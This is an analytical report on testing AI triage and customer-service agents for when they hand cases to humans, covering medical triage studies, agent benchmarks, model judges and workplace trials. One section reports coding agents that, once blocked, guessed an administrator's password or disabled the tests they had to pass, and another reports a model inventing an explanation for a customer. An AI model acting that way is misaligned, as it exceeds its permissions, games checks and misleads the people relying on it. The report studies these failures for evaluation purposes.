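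OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that the company was still improving it. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer is a poor defence, because the company had also said the product helps people judge how urgently they should see a clinician, and people with emergencies will ask it anyway.

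The objection about follow-up questions is much stronger. Referees raised related points before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. One wrote that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type. Another didn't think the prompts looked like a patient's, and suggested letting the model answer freely. The same referee noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions, with asthma causing most of the misses, and that the figure of 960 runs overstated the size of the test because most variations barely changed the answers. The referee is right, since the 64 emergency responses came from 16 nearly identical versions of each of four cases, which makes them weak evidence about emergencies in general.

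Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform better with real patients, because tidy, complete vignettes are the best case. But real patients can answer questions, and the prompt did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask any.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 vignettes on six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variation of each, a white man with no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. They varied the wording of the case, using either the original text or a rewrite in a patient's voice that kept the same facts. They also varied the form of the answer, which was either a letter or ordinary prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers to the four-level scale. For the four emergency vignettes, these were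 the rates of under-triage:

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Given the same four cases, the same models missed between a sixth and a half of the emergencies, depending on the format. In the patient-voice test with prose answers, every "miss" was advice to see someone that day or soon after, which counted as the 24-to-48-hour level. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. When the models had to answer with a letter, they sent every ketoacidosis case to the emergency department.

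ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four basic vignettes, or 25%, which is hardly different from 17% with so few cases. The drop from 52% to 17% between the two studies therefore doesn't show that models improved.

Most of the remaining misses involve the asthma patient described by symptoms alone, whom the models usually rated below an emergency in every format. The physician who audited the retest did not agree that this patient needed the emergency department, so the widely reported 52% depends heavily on a case on which doctors disagree. The retest does not affect the suicide-alert result, because it used the models without the product's banner.

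Fraile Navarro and colleagues also revised their earlier claim. Their first experiment, on 17 cases they had created with language models, suggested that models triage better when they receive natural messages and can answer freely. For one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only four of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in prose. In the fuller retest, prose answers were slightly worse than letters overall. They now argue that format can shift the result in either direction. They acknowledge that because each format produced a new answer, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

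About 60% of the prose answers in the retest made the decision depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A clinic's agent that asks about ketones and waits for the answer may reach the right decision, which a single-message test can't measure. But an agent that says "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" leaves the hand-over to the patient. If the patient then hangs up, nobody at the clinic knows whether the ketones were high.

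OpenAI has since updated its products. In June it announced that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July it announced a space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Outside tests are better evidence than these announcements, and they show that newer models still miss emergencies, though less often than the 52% would suggest. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 responses to high-risk questions (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 in eleven (22%).

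In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The reasoning behind these errors resembled that in the asthma answers. The chatbots often identified severe deterioration but rated the case "urgent" rather than "emergency" because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent, treating the absence of these standard emergency signs as reassurance.

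*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* found that 88% of the models' errors were recommendations for more urgent care than the case needed. With the default prompt, the models caught every emergency but correctly identified only 13.4% of the cases suited to self-care. The test included only two emergencies, so it can't show that models are safe. It does suggest that a supplier could make triage somewhat safer by accepting more needless hand-overs, which is usually the right choice under the cost rule.

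### People using the same models

In all of these tests, someone else had already written the patient's account. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary people do this instead. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

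The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming conditions. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

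Bean and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

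The rest of the gap arose after the model had given a relevant answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant trusted an answer because the AI had seemed confident.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that only the first had used the phrase "the worst headache I've ever had". A nurse who heard about a sudden headache could have asked how it compared with earlier ones.

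A clinic's agent can avoid part of this gap by putting the call in the nurses' queue itself, so the caller doesn't have to pick the right condition from a list or decide whether to act on it. But it can't avoid the loss of information at the start, which was large. If the caller never mentions a long flight, an agent that would recognise a blood clot from the full story may book a routine appointment.

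The participants used the models from August to October 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models are far more capable and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this guarantees better results with people. In their data, the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did.

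The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got either every trial right or every trial wrong. Their success in a scenario was a poor predictor of real people's success. A supplier's test with simulated callers could therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

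### Counting each kind of error separately

Verily Health, a health technology company, used simulated patients to test its Personal Health Assistant, which is built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, reports separate rates for under-triage and over-triage and compares them with limits the company set in advance. The researchers generated cases from a published manual for telephone nurses, and a simulated patient revealed the details of each case gradually as the assistant asked questions. Five physicians rated each case without seeing the assistant's answer, and their most common rating became the standard.

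The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), sending 27 to non-urgent follow-up and one to self-care. It also told 56 of 305 patients who needed non-urgent follow-up (18.4%) to look after themselves. It over-triaged 40 of the 364 cases that were not urgent (11.0%). To pass on each measure, the assistant needed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. It failed on urgent under-triage, where the interval ran up to 9.8% and the limit was 5%. It also failed the 15% limit for non-urgent under-triage, but it easily passed the 30% limit for over-triage.

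This result is more credible because Verily published a failure from a study that it funded and that only its own employees carried out. The assistant missed too many urgent cases but over-triaged only about a third as much as it was allowed to, which suggests adjusting it to rate more cases as urgent.

When all the physicians agreed that a case was urgent, the assistant missed three of 312 (1.0%). It therefore missed 25 of the 94 urgent cases on which they disagreed (27%). Some of those cases may not really have been urgent, but a clinic can't leave them out of its tests, because they are the calls for which it most needs a nurse. A supplier that tests only on cases where all the physicians agree will report a miss rate several times too low.

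If the example clinic's agent had the Verily assistant's error rates, it would miss about 14 of the 200 urgent calls each month instead of 20. The assistant sent 17 of the 364 non-urgent cases to immediate care, and at that rate the clinic's agent would make about 460 needless hand-overs a month instead of 720. At the earlier prices of $5 for a review and $5,000 for a miss, the total cost would be about $73,000 a month, which is less than $104,500 but more than the $50,000 it would cost for a nurse to take every call.

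Even these rates may be better than a real clinic would achieve. The assistant received detailed medical records for every patient, including a visit within the past year, and many callers would have no such record. The simulated patients also described their symptoms consistently, which people in pain often fail to do.

### How often nurses miss urgent calls

A miss rate of 7% needs a human comparison, since nurses and call handlers also miss urgent problems. Researchers measure how often they do so with a different kind of simulated patient, someone who rings a real service and acts out a prepared case without revealing that it is a test. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) used such callers to test 17 Dutch centres that answer calls outside surgery hours. The callers presented seven cases to each centre three times over a year, making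 357 calls in total. The cases involved symptoms that people often report to such centres, and each had a straightforward correct outcome.

Staff chose the right outcome in only 58% of the calls and underestimated the urgency, the more dangerous error, in 41%, according to *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, an editorial about the study. General practitioners did little better than staff with less training. Another Dutch study, *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives*, used five simulated patients and found that nurses missed about a quarter of the urgent cases (a sensitivity of 76%).

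Triage looks much safer in reviews of real calls. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers and colleagues, 2011) reviewed research up to March 2010 and found that triage was safe for an average of 97% of patients across 13 observational studies. Both results can be true because most real callers are not seriously ill. If nurses on the example clinic line missed half of the 200 urgent calls, triage would still be "safe" for 99% of callers. The review rightly treated studies with high-risk simulated patients separately. Newer work also rates recordings of real calls, as *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) did for general practitioners, nurses and physicians in Denmark. Recordings capture how real people describe their symptoms, but raters still can't assess anything the caller didn't mention.

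The rates of 7% for the Verily assistant and 24% for the Dutch nurses aren't enough to conclude that the AI is safer, because the cases differed and the nurses had to get the story from a human caller. Studies also define under-triage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the study with the lowest rate may have counted only errors likely to cause harm. A fair test would have the same simulated patients call both the agent and the nurses. Until someone runs one, a clinic shouldn't assume that its nurses are catching nearly every urgent call, or that an agent with a good score on written cases would catch more.

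### What written cases leave out

The miss rate in a test on written cases depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses about asthma and ketoacidosis, and in none of 128 about stroke and the other textbook emergencies. The combined rate is 17%, but a different mix of these cases could give any rate from zero to 52%. A clinic needs to know the rate for the urgent calls it receives, which can't be measured with cases chosen to cover many areas of medicine.

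Overall accuracy depends even more on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy on a set where half of the cases needed immediate emergency care, whereas only 2% of calls to the clinic line are urgent. Building test cases from the records of a working service gives a more realistic mix of problems. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* does this with first contacts to 116117, Germany's medical on-call line. But those records contain what the triage process captured, which may be tidier than what the patient said.

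Much of the difficulty in triage lies in turning the patient's words into a clear clinical description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", because most tests begin after someone has formulated the case. It cites a classic study in which doctors had reached the diagnosis they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. A written case supplies that history to the model. A doctor writing up the swollen calf would probably put "one-sided calf swelling after a long flight", so the model would never have to work out what a boot that doesn't fit might mean. A typed case also can't include a misheard word, a bad phone line or a caller who gives up halfway.

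These tests score a model's recommendations, but a clinic also needs to know whether its agent acts on them. An agent could choose the right triage level for every vignette and still fail to transfer calls. To detect such failures, testers have to give the agent a working queue and check whether each urgent case arrives in it.

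## Tests of agents that can transfer a case to a person

Agent benchmarks supply at least a simulated queue. Researchers put the agent in a copy of a customer-service system, send it an artificial customer and check what it does. Most of these tests concern shops, airlines and software repair, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a clinic's agent would fail. But the tests cover the decision to hand over a case and the transfer itself, which written cases leave out.

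### How a benchmark scores a hand-over

In a typical benchmark, a second language model plays the customer and reveals the details of a private brief during the conversation. A written policy specifies what the agent may do and when it has to pass the case to a person. The agent has tools to look up records, change them and transfer the case. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's actions and the state of the database with the correct ones. In a test of the swollen calf, the brief would include the long flight, the policy would require a same-day task for any suspected clot, and the program would check for that task in the nurses' queue.

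Yao and colleagues used this design in tau-bench (2024), which covers retail and airline service. Barres and colleagues added telecoms support in tau²-bench, where the simulated customer can also take actions. Purwar and Choudhary built a version for voice as well as text, and their paper, *MM-tau-p²* (2026), explains the scoring. Each task comes with a list of the tool calls an ideal agent would make. The scoring program checks that the agent made those calls with the right details and that the database ended up in the right state.

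Checks like these can fail a good agent. In one retail task, the simulated customer is supposed to ask about exchanging two products and drop one at the last minute. When the customer dropped it early, the agent had no reason to look that product up, but the check counted the missing look-up as a failure.

Tests that check only the final state of the database can also pass a bad agent. If a transfer changes nothing in the database, an agent that apologises and ends the conversation leaves the same records as one that transfers the customer. A test can distinguish the two by checking for a list of required tool calls. A clinic that commissions a test should first run it on an agent that never transfers anyone, and make sure that agent fails.

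*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores its customer-service cases more strictly. The agent has to look up the required facts before deciding, make the decision the policy prescribes, carry it out, and end the conversation correctly, by either closing the case or notifying a manager. An escalation doesn't count if the agent promises it but never enters it.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents with spoken calls between two programs. The 213 scenarios cover airline service, human resources in healthcare and IT support. Each scenario has a decision tree that fixes what the caller wants, so that a failure is the agent's fault rather than the result of a caller changing their mind. At the end, the scoring program compares a hash of the database, a short code that differs if anything in the records differs, with the hash of the correct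 result. To pass on accuracy, the agent must also follow the policy and pronounce names, codes and amounts correctly.

The simulated caller needs checking too. In four of the systems tested, Bogavelli and colleagues had to repeat 12.0% of the trials because the caller had made a mistake, almost always by not following its instructions. They also found that accents and background noise lowered some scores by up to 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a supplier has tested its agent only on typed text, the clinic therefore knows little about how the agent handles a caller on a bad line.

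### How sure a model has to be before it acts

The cost rule sets how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight language models need to be without a rule. They used decisions with a recorded human answer, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender approved a loan. For each decision, they gave the model a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model predicted the answer, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers fitted a line to the results to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

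This implied threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question. It was 92% for Llama 4 Maverick and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, meaning that on the fitted line these two would escalate more often than not even when their answer was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A supplier who swapped one for the other to save money or improve accuracy could therefore move the threshold by 38 percentage points without changing the instructions.

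To measure the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, recorded how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The method assumes that a model takes the hint at face value, so the exact figures are uncertain. Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. A clinic that checked only the average could miss an agent that escalates too many rashes and too few cases of chest pain.

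The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
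| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen how bad each outcome would be barely helped unless the model was also allowed to reason. A line in the agent's instructions such as "missing an urgent call is a thousand times worse than a needless transfer" may therefore have less effect than the clinic expects, and the clinic should test whether it has any.

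Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on film recommendations, which the fine-tuning had not covered.

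Without the hint, this fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly with that number. This often still gave the right answer when errors were treated as very minor or very serious, because the answer was then the same for a wide range of accuracies. When an error was treated as four times as bad as escalating, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

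Phone calls don't come with a hint. At the clinic's prices, where the agent needs to be 99.9% sure, a model that always guessed 80% would hand over all 10,000 calls. That is safe, but the clinic could have done it without an agent. The training taught the model to apply the cost rule, which ordinary code can do in one line, but didn't help it with the hard part, estimating the probability.

Most of the models in this experiment were small or are now old, so a clinic should measure the threshold of the model it plans to use, and measure it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

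### Agents that see the problem and carry on

A caller's symptoms are ambiguous, so an agent that fails to pass on a caller with a clot may not have recognised it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave coding agents 102 software repair tasks and broke the environment in ways that only a person could fix, for instance by locking the files the agent had to edit. For each fault, they defined what an agent must have seen to know it was stuck. With locked files, this was a refused edit, followed by either a check of who owned the files or a refused attempt to change the permissions.

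Without a handover tool, the agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of the blocked runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of them continued to the 80-step limit. They could have stopped at any time by submitting the work as unverified. In about 4% of runs, the agent did something unsafe after it had the evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling the tests it was supposed to pass.

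Chen and colleagues then added a tool that files a ticket for a human, and told the agent to use it for problems it couldn't fix. The share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe action fell to 0.7%. This is encouraging for clinics because a clearly labelled way to reach a person is cheap to build. But some models hardly used the tool. The last column shows the share of blocked runs that ended with a ticket a person could act on, calculated by multiplying the other two columns.

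| Model | Runs with a ticket | Tickets with enough information | Runs with a usable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 92.1% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 87.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 69.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 52.7% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 59.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 86.9% | 17% |

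Kimi K2.5 escalated four times as often as Qwen3-Coder 30B, but nearly half of its tickets left out something the recipient needed. Almost every ticket from every model named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% of them didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed and checked. On a clinic line, the equivalent would be a task that reads "possible clot, please ring" but leaves out that the agent has already told the caller to rest the leg and wait. The nurse would have to start the conversation again, and might not learn about the bad advice.

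The quality scores may be biased, because GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the tickets, including its own, which scored best. Chen and colleagues hid which model had written each ticket, but a model may still give higher scores to text in its own style.

Making it easier to hand over also produced some needless tickets. In a separate set of tasks, where the fault cleared if the agent tried again, GPT-5.6 Terra escalated nine times before the fault had cleared. Its success rate on recoverable faults dropped from 70.1% to 63.7%. That would be a good tradeoff given how the clinic weighs missed handoffs against needless ones, though a software company might weigh them differently.

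For Qwen3-Coder 30B, the researchers tried a monitor made of ordinary code. When it detected a pattern such as the refused edit and the refused permission change, it reminded the model to consider what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket. On a new set of 102 tasks, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. When the researchers then removed the obstacle, the share of repairs completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on unblocked tasks hardly changed. Unlike a mandatory trigger, which would have filed the ticket itself, the monitor left the decision to the model, which still failed to escalate in more than half of the blocked runs.

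### Customers who want reasons and customers who give up

To test the effect of customers' behavior, Deng and colleagues ran each of 132 customer-service cases with a neutral customer and with eight others who had the same problem but behaved differently. Across the 14 models in their main comparison, the customer's behavior made little difference to whether the agent decided correctly, but much more to how the conversation ended.

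Deng and colleagues tested 20 models on a case in which a shop had mistakenly removed a free-returns service from a customer's plan. All 20 checked the record and restored the service. The neutral customer then said thank you and left, but a customer who wanted to know the reason asked which rule had caused the mistake. In that version, 17 of the 20 models replied that they couldn't see the cause and passed the case to a manager, although the shop's policy allowed that only after a refusal. Over all 41 approved cases of this kind, the agents passed 31.2% of the customers who asked for reasons to a manager, compared with 3.8% of the neutral ones.

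Whether these hand-overs were needless depends on one's view of the policy. In the transcript with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent offered a manager and the customer said yes. A patient who still wants an explanation from a person after talking to a machine should usually get one, and at $5 a review the clinic can afford it. Suppressing such transfers is also risky. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the three models that closed the case as the policy required, invented a detail when it told the customer that the error had happened "during an update".

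The opposite failure is more serious. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. One type of customer said "never mind" as soon as the agent refused, and left before it had done the rest. The share of conversations that went wrong only at the end rose from 0.7% with the neutral customer to 25.0% with this type. These are silent drops, because the agent understood the request and made the right decision, and the customer seemed to withdraw the request.

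A clinic can prevent most drops of this kind by having the agent put a task in the nurses' queue as soon as it suspects a clot. A nurse will then ring back even if the caller hangs up a second later, as long as the phone system has recorded the number. If the agent first explains, then offers a call back, then asks for a number, an impatient caller can hang up at any of those three points before the task is queued.

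Across all types of customer, the best current models did well on the cases that required an escalation. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96.3% of them, GPT-6 Astra 91.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 90.1%, while MiniMax M3, which ran with its reasoning switched off, completed 17.1%. Some of the failures came from skipping a look-up rather than failing to transfer the case. The figures also depend on how often customers give up. Deng and colleagues chose that rate for the test, so a clinic would have to measure it among its own callers.

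### A bank's test of its own agent

Developers also test agents for their own services. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat agent at NatWest, a British bank, that questions customers who report suspicious payments and sorts the cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A second model monitors the conversation for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs such customers elsewhere, such as to a specialist team's phone line. Atreya and colleagues report that it detected these situations with precision and recall above 90%.

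Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of hand-overs that were needed. Both figures come from scripted trigger phrases and test prompts, so they are less reassuring than they sound. Trigger phrases can show that the agent reacts to the signs of distress its developers thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how it treats a frightened customer who hides their fear. The bank's larger test, with about 3,000 simulated customers based on transcripts of real calls, measured how well the agent sorted the cases.

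Precision also depends on how many of the test messages called for a hand-over. If half of them did, recall and precision of 90% would mean that the agent caught 90% of the customers who needed a person and needlessly transferred 10% of those who didn't. With the same error rates on the clinic line, where only 200 of 10,000 calls are urgent, the agent would hand over 180 urgent calls and 980 routine ones. Its precision would be 16% even though the agent hadn't changed, which would confuse a manager who expected the reported "above 90%".

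Test cases can also come from an older bot's failures. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested a support agent, which could choose to hand off, on 500 real requests that the older bot had failed to deal with and a human had handled. The agent's final version made unsupported statements in 8.6% of its written answers, down from 13.6% in an earlier version, and gave a written answer to 88.9% of requests, up from 60.2%. But it addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, down from 80.4%. Since an agent can answer more often and with fewer unsupported statements while getting worse at recognising what a request is about, a test of hand-overs has to measure that recognition separately.

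### When the judge is also a model

A program can check whether a transfer took place, but not whether the agent was polite or explained the policy correctly. Researchers and companies therefore often have a language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent followed its instructions. Many also use it to judge the transfers.

In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent follows policy. They generated 318 conversations in which they had secretly replaced some of the agent's instructions with wrong ones, so they knew exactly where it broke the real policy. In one, a passenger reports that the airline has damaged their wheelchair. The policy requires the agent to "transfer to a human agent or claims workflow", but the agent apologises and handles the whole claim itself, asking for a damage report and evidence. GPT-5, acting as judge,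 found no violation because the agent had "started a claims workflow, which satisfies the required routing".

Yang and colleagues count GPT-5's judgment as a clear mistake because no transfer happened. The policy's wording makes this more debatable, and a human reviewer in a hurry might have agreed with GPT-5. Either way, a passenger who has lost the use of a wheelchair is talking to a machine, and the quality report lists the conversation as compliant. A clearer policy would name the team that must receive the case, so that a program could check whether the team received it.

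This type of error was common. The researchers examined 62 violations that GPT-5 had missed in airline conversations, and in 25 of them it had accepted something that resembled the required action. Overall, GPT-5 detected 78% of the violations in healthcare conversations, 84% in insurance and 81% in airline service, while Gemini 3 Pro detected between 91% and 95%. Yang and colleagues had deliberately kept violations that another model judge failed to notice, so ordinary mistakes are probably easier to catch. But a judge that finds 80% of missed hand-overs makes an agent look better than it is. If the clinic's agent dropped 20 of 200 urgent calls, the judge would find 16, and the clinic would believe that the agent's miss rate was 8% instead of 10%.

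Judges can also mark a correct transfer as a failure. In the telecoms tasks that Purwar and Choudhary used, a customer with a locked SIM card has to be transferred to a human because the agent can't unlock it. As judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 sometimes gave the agent credit for recognising this and sometimes failed it for not solving the problem, even though the conversations were similar and the instructions identical. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state that a locked SIM requires a transfer, which resolved two of the disputed cases, but three still received split verdicts.

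GPT-5 was generally a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. It tended to accept any escalation, including ones that should have failed, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything, and its pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher. The choice of judge can therefore decide which agent a company buys and shape how later versions behave. If developers improve an agent against a judge that treats transfers as failures, the agent will learn to keep difficult cases, which are the ones most likely to need a person.

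As a judge at NatWest, GPT-4.1 agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time about facts, relevance and compliance, but only about 60% of the time about empathy and the customer's frustration. That makes it a poor judge of whether the agent should have noticed that somebody was in distress. In planted test cases, the testers know where each case should go, so a few lines of code can check that it reached the right queue, without a model judge.

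### Why one run per test overstates reliability

A language model can respond differently to the same call on two occasions. Suppose a supplier tests an agent once on each of 200 urgent cases, and the agent hands over 180. This result could come from an agent that always misses the same 20 cases or from one that has a 10% chance of missing any case on any run.

Both agents have an average miss rate of 10%. A single run gives a fair estimate of that average but doesn't show which cases are safe. If each case ran five times, the first agent would hand over 180 cases every time, while the second would do so for only about 118, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. Passing the chest pain test once is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for the second agent than for the first.

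Single-run results become misleading when someone reruns only the failed cases. With the second agent, a supplier could rerun the 20 missed cases without changing anything and see 18 pass. The supplier might then announce that it had fixed the problem and that the agent now caught 198 of 200 cases, or 99%, even though the agent would still miss 10% of cases in the clinic.

Bogavelli and colleagues tested how consistently 12 voice systems succeed over repeated tries. They counted a scenario towards pass@k if the agent succeeded at least once in k tries, and used pass^k to measure whether it succeeded every time. For the median system, the two accuracy figures differed by 0.44, meaning that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 44% of the scenarios. A demonstration that shows the best of several attempts is close to pass@k, so it can overstate how reliably the agent would handle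 a patient with a clot, who gets only one attempt.

If an agent's misses are random, a clinic can catch more of them by running the agent twice on each call and handing the call over if either run flags it. If misses and needless hand-overs are both independent from one run to the next, the clinic's 20 missed hand-overs would fall to two, saving $90,000 a month at the earlier prices. Needless hand-overs would rise from 720 to about 1,390, adding roughly $3,400 in review costs.

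Running a test a second time doesn't help if the agent's misses are systematic. An agent that doesn't understand that "like a boot that doesn't fit" can describe a swollen leg will probably misjudge that caller in every one of five identical test runs. Testers therefore have to vary the wording as well as repeat the run, preferably with phrases from real callers, because developers and their simulated patients tend to just say "swollen leg".

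## Trials of AI triage in working services

A trial tests an agent with real customers or patients and the staff who serve them. It can therefore measure things that benchmark designers have to assume, such as whether a worker who is busy with two other customers steps in and fixes a conversation that the agent has mishandled.

### Alibaba's experiment with 647 workers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it. Neither group had the agent for the first two weeks of the month, and only the first group had it for the remaining 17 days. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods.

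Alibaba's software labelled 5.8% of all chats as suitable for the agent. In the first group, the agent answered the suitable chats, following the same standard procedures as the workers. Each chat had a designated worker, who could watch it on a screen while handling others. Workers had about three chats open at once on average.

A chat could pass from the agent to the worker in three ways. One program checked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do, and another checked for signs of frustration or doubt. The worker could also step in before either program triggered a handoff. The worker then finished the chat in each case.

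Across the suitable chats, the agent made conversations about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant. Ratings rose by 0.09 for the chats that the supervising workers handled themselves, apparently because the workers switched away from those chats less often. Nurses freed from routine calls might also handle their remaining calls better.

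To compare the types of hand-over, the researchers paired each of the agent's chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The paired chats involved the same kind of problem and had similar first messages, customers and workers. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their pairs.

| How the worker came to take over | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
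|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Customer frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in early | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No hand-over | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

The duration percentages in the table differ from those in the paper, which include a 64.6% reduction for chats without a hand-over. The paper uses the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages, while the table shows them converted to percentage changes. The 3.2-point fall in returning customers is only weak evidence of an improvement, and the two smaller changes in that column are indistinguishable from zero.

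### Why taking over from a frustrated customer worked less well

When the agent handed over a chat only because the request was beyond its abilities, the chat took longer, but the customer was as satisfied as if a worker had handled it from the start. When the customer was already frustrated, the worker usually couldn't bring their satisfaction back up to that level.

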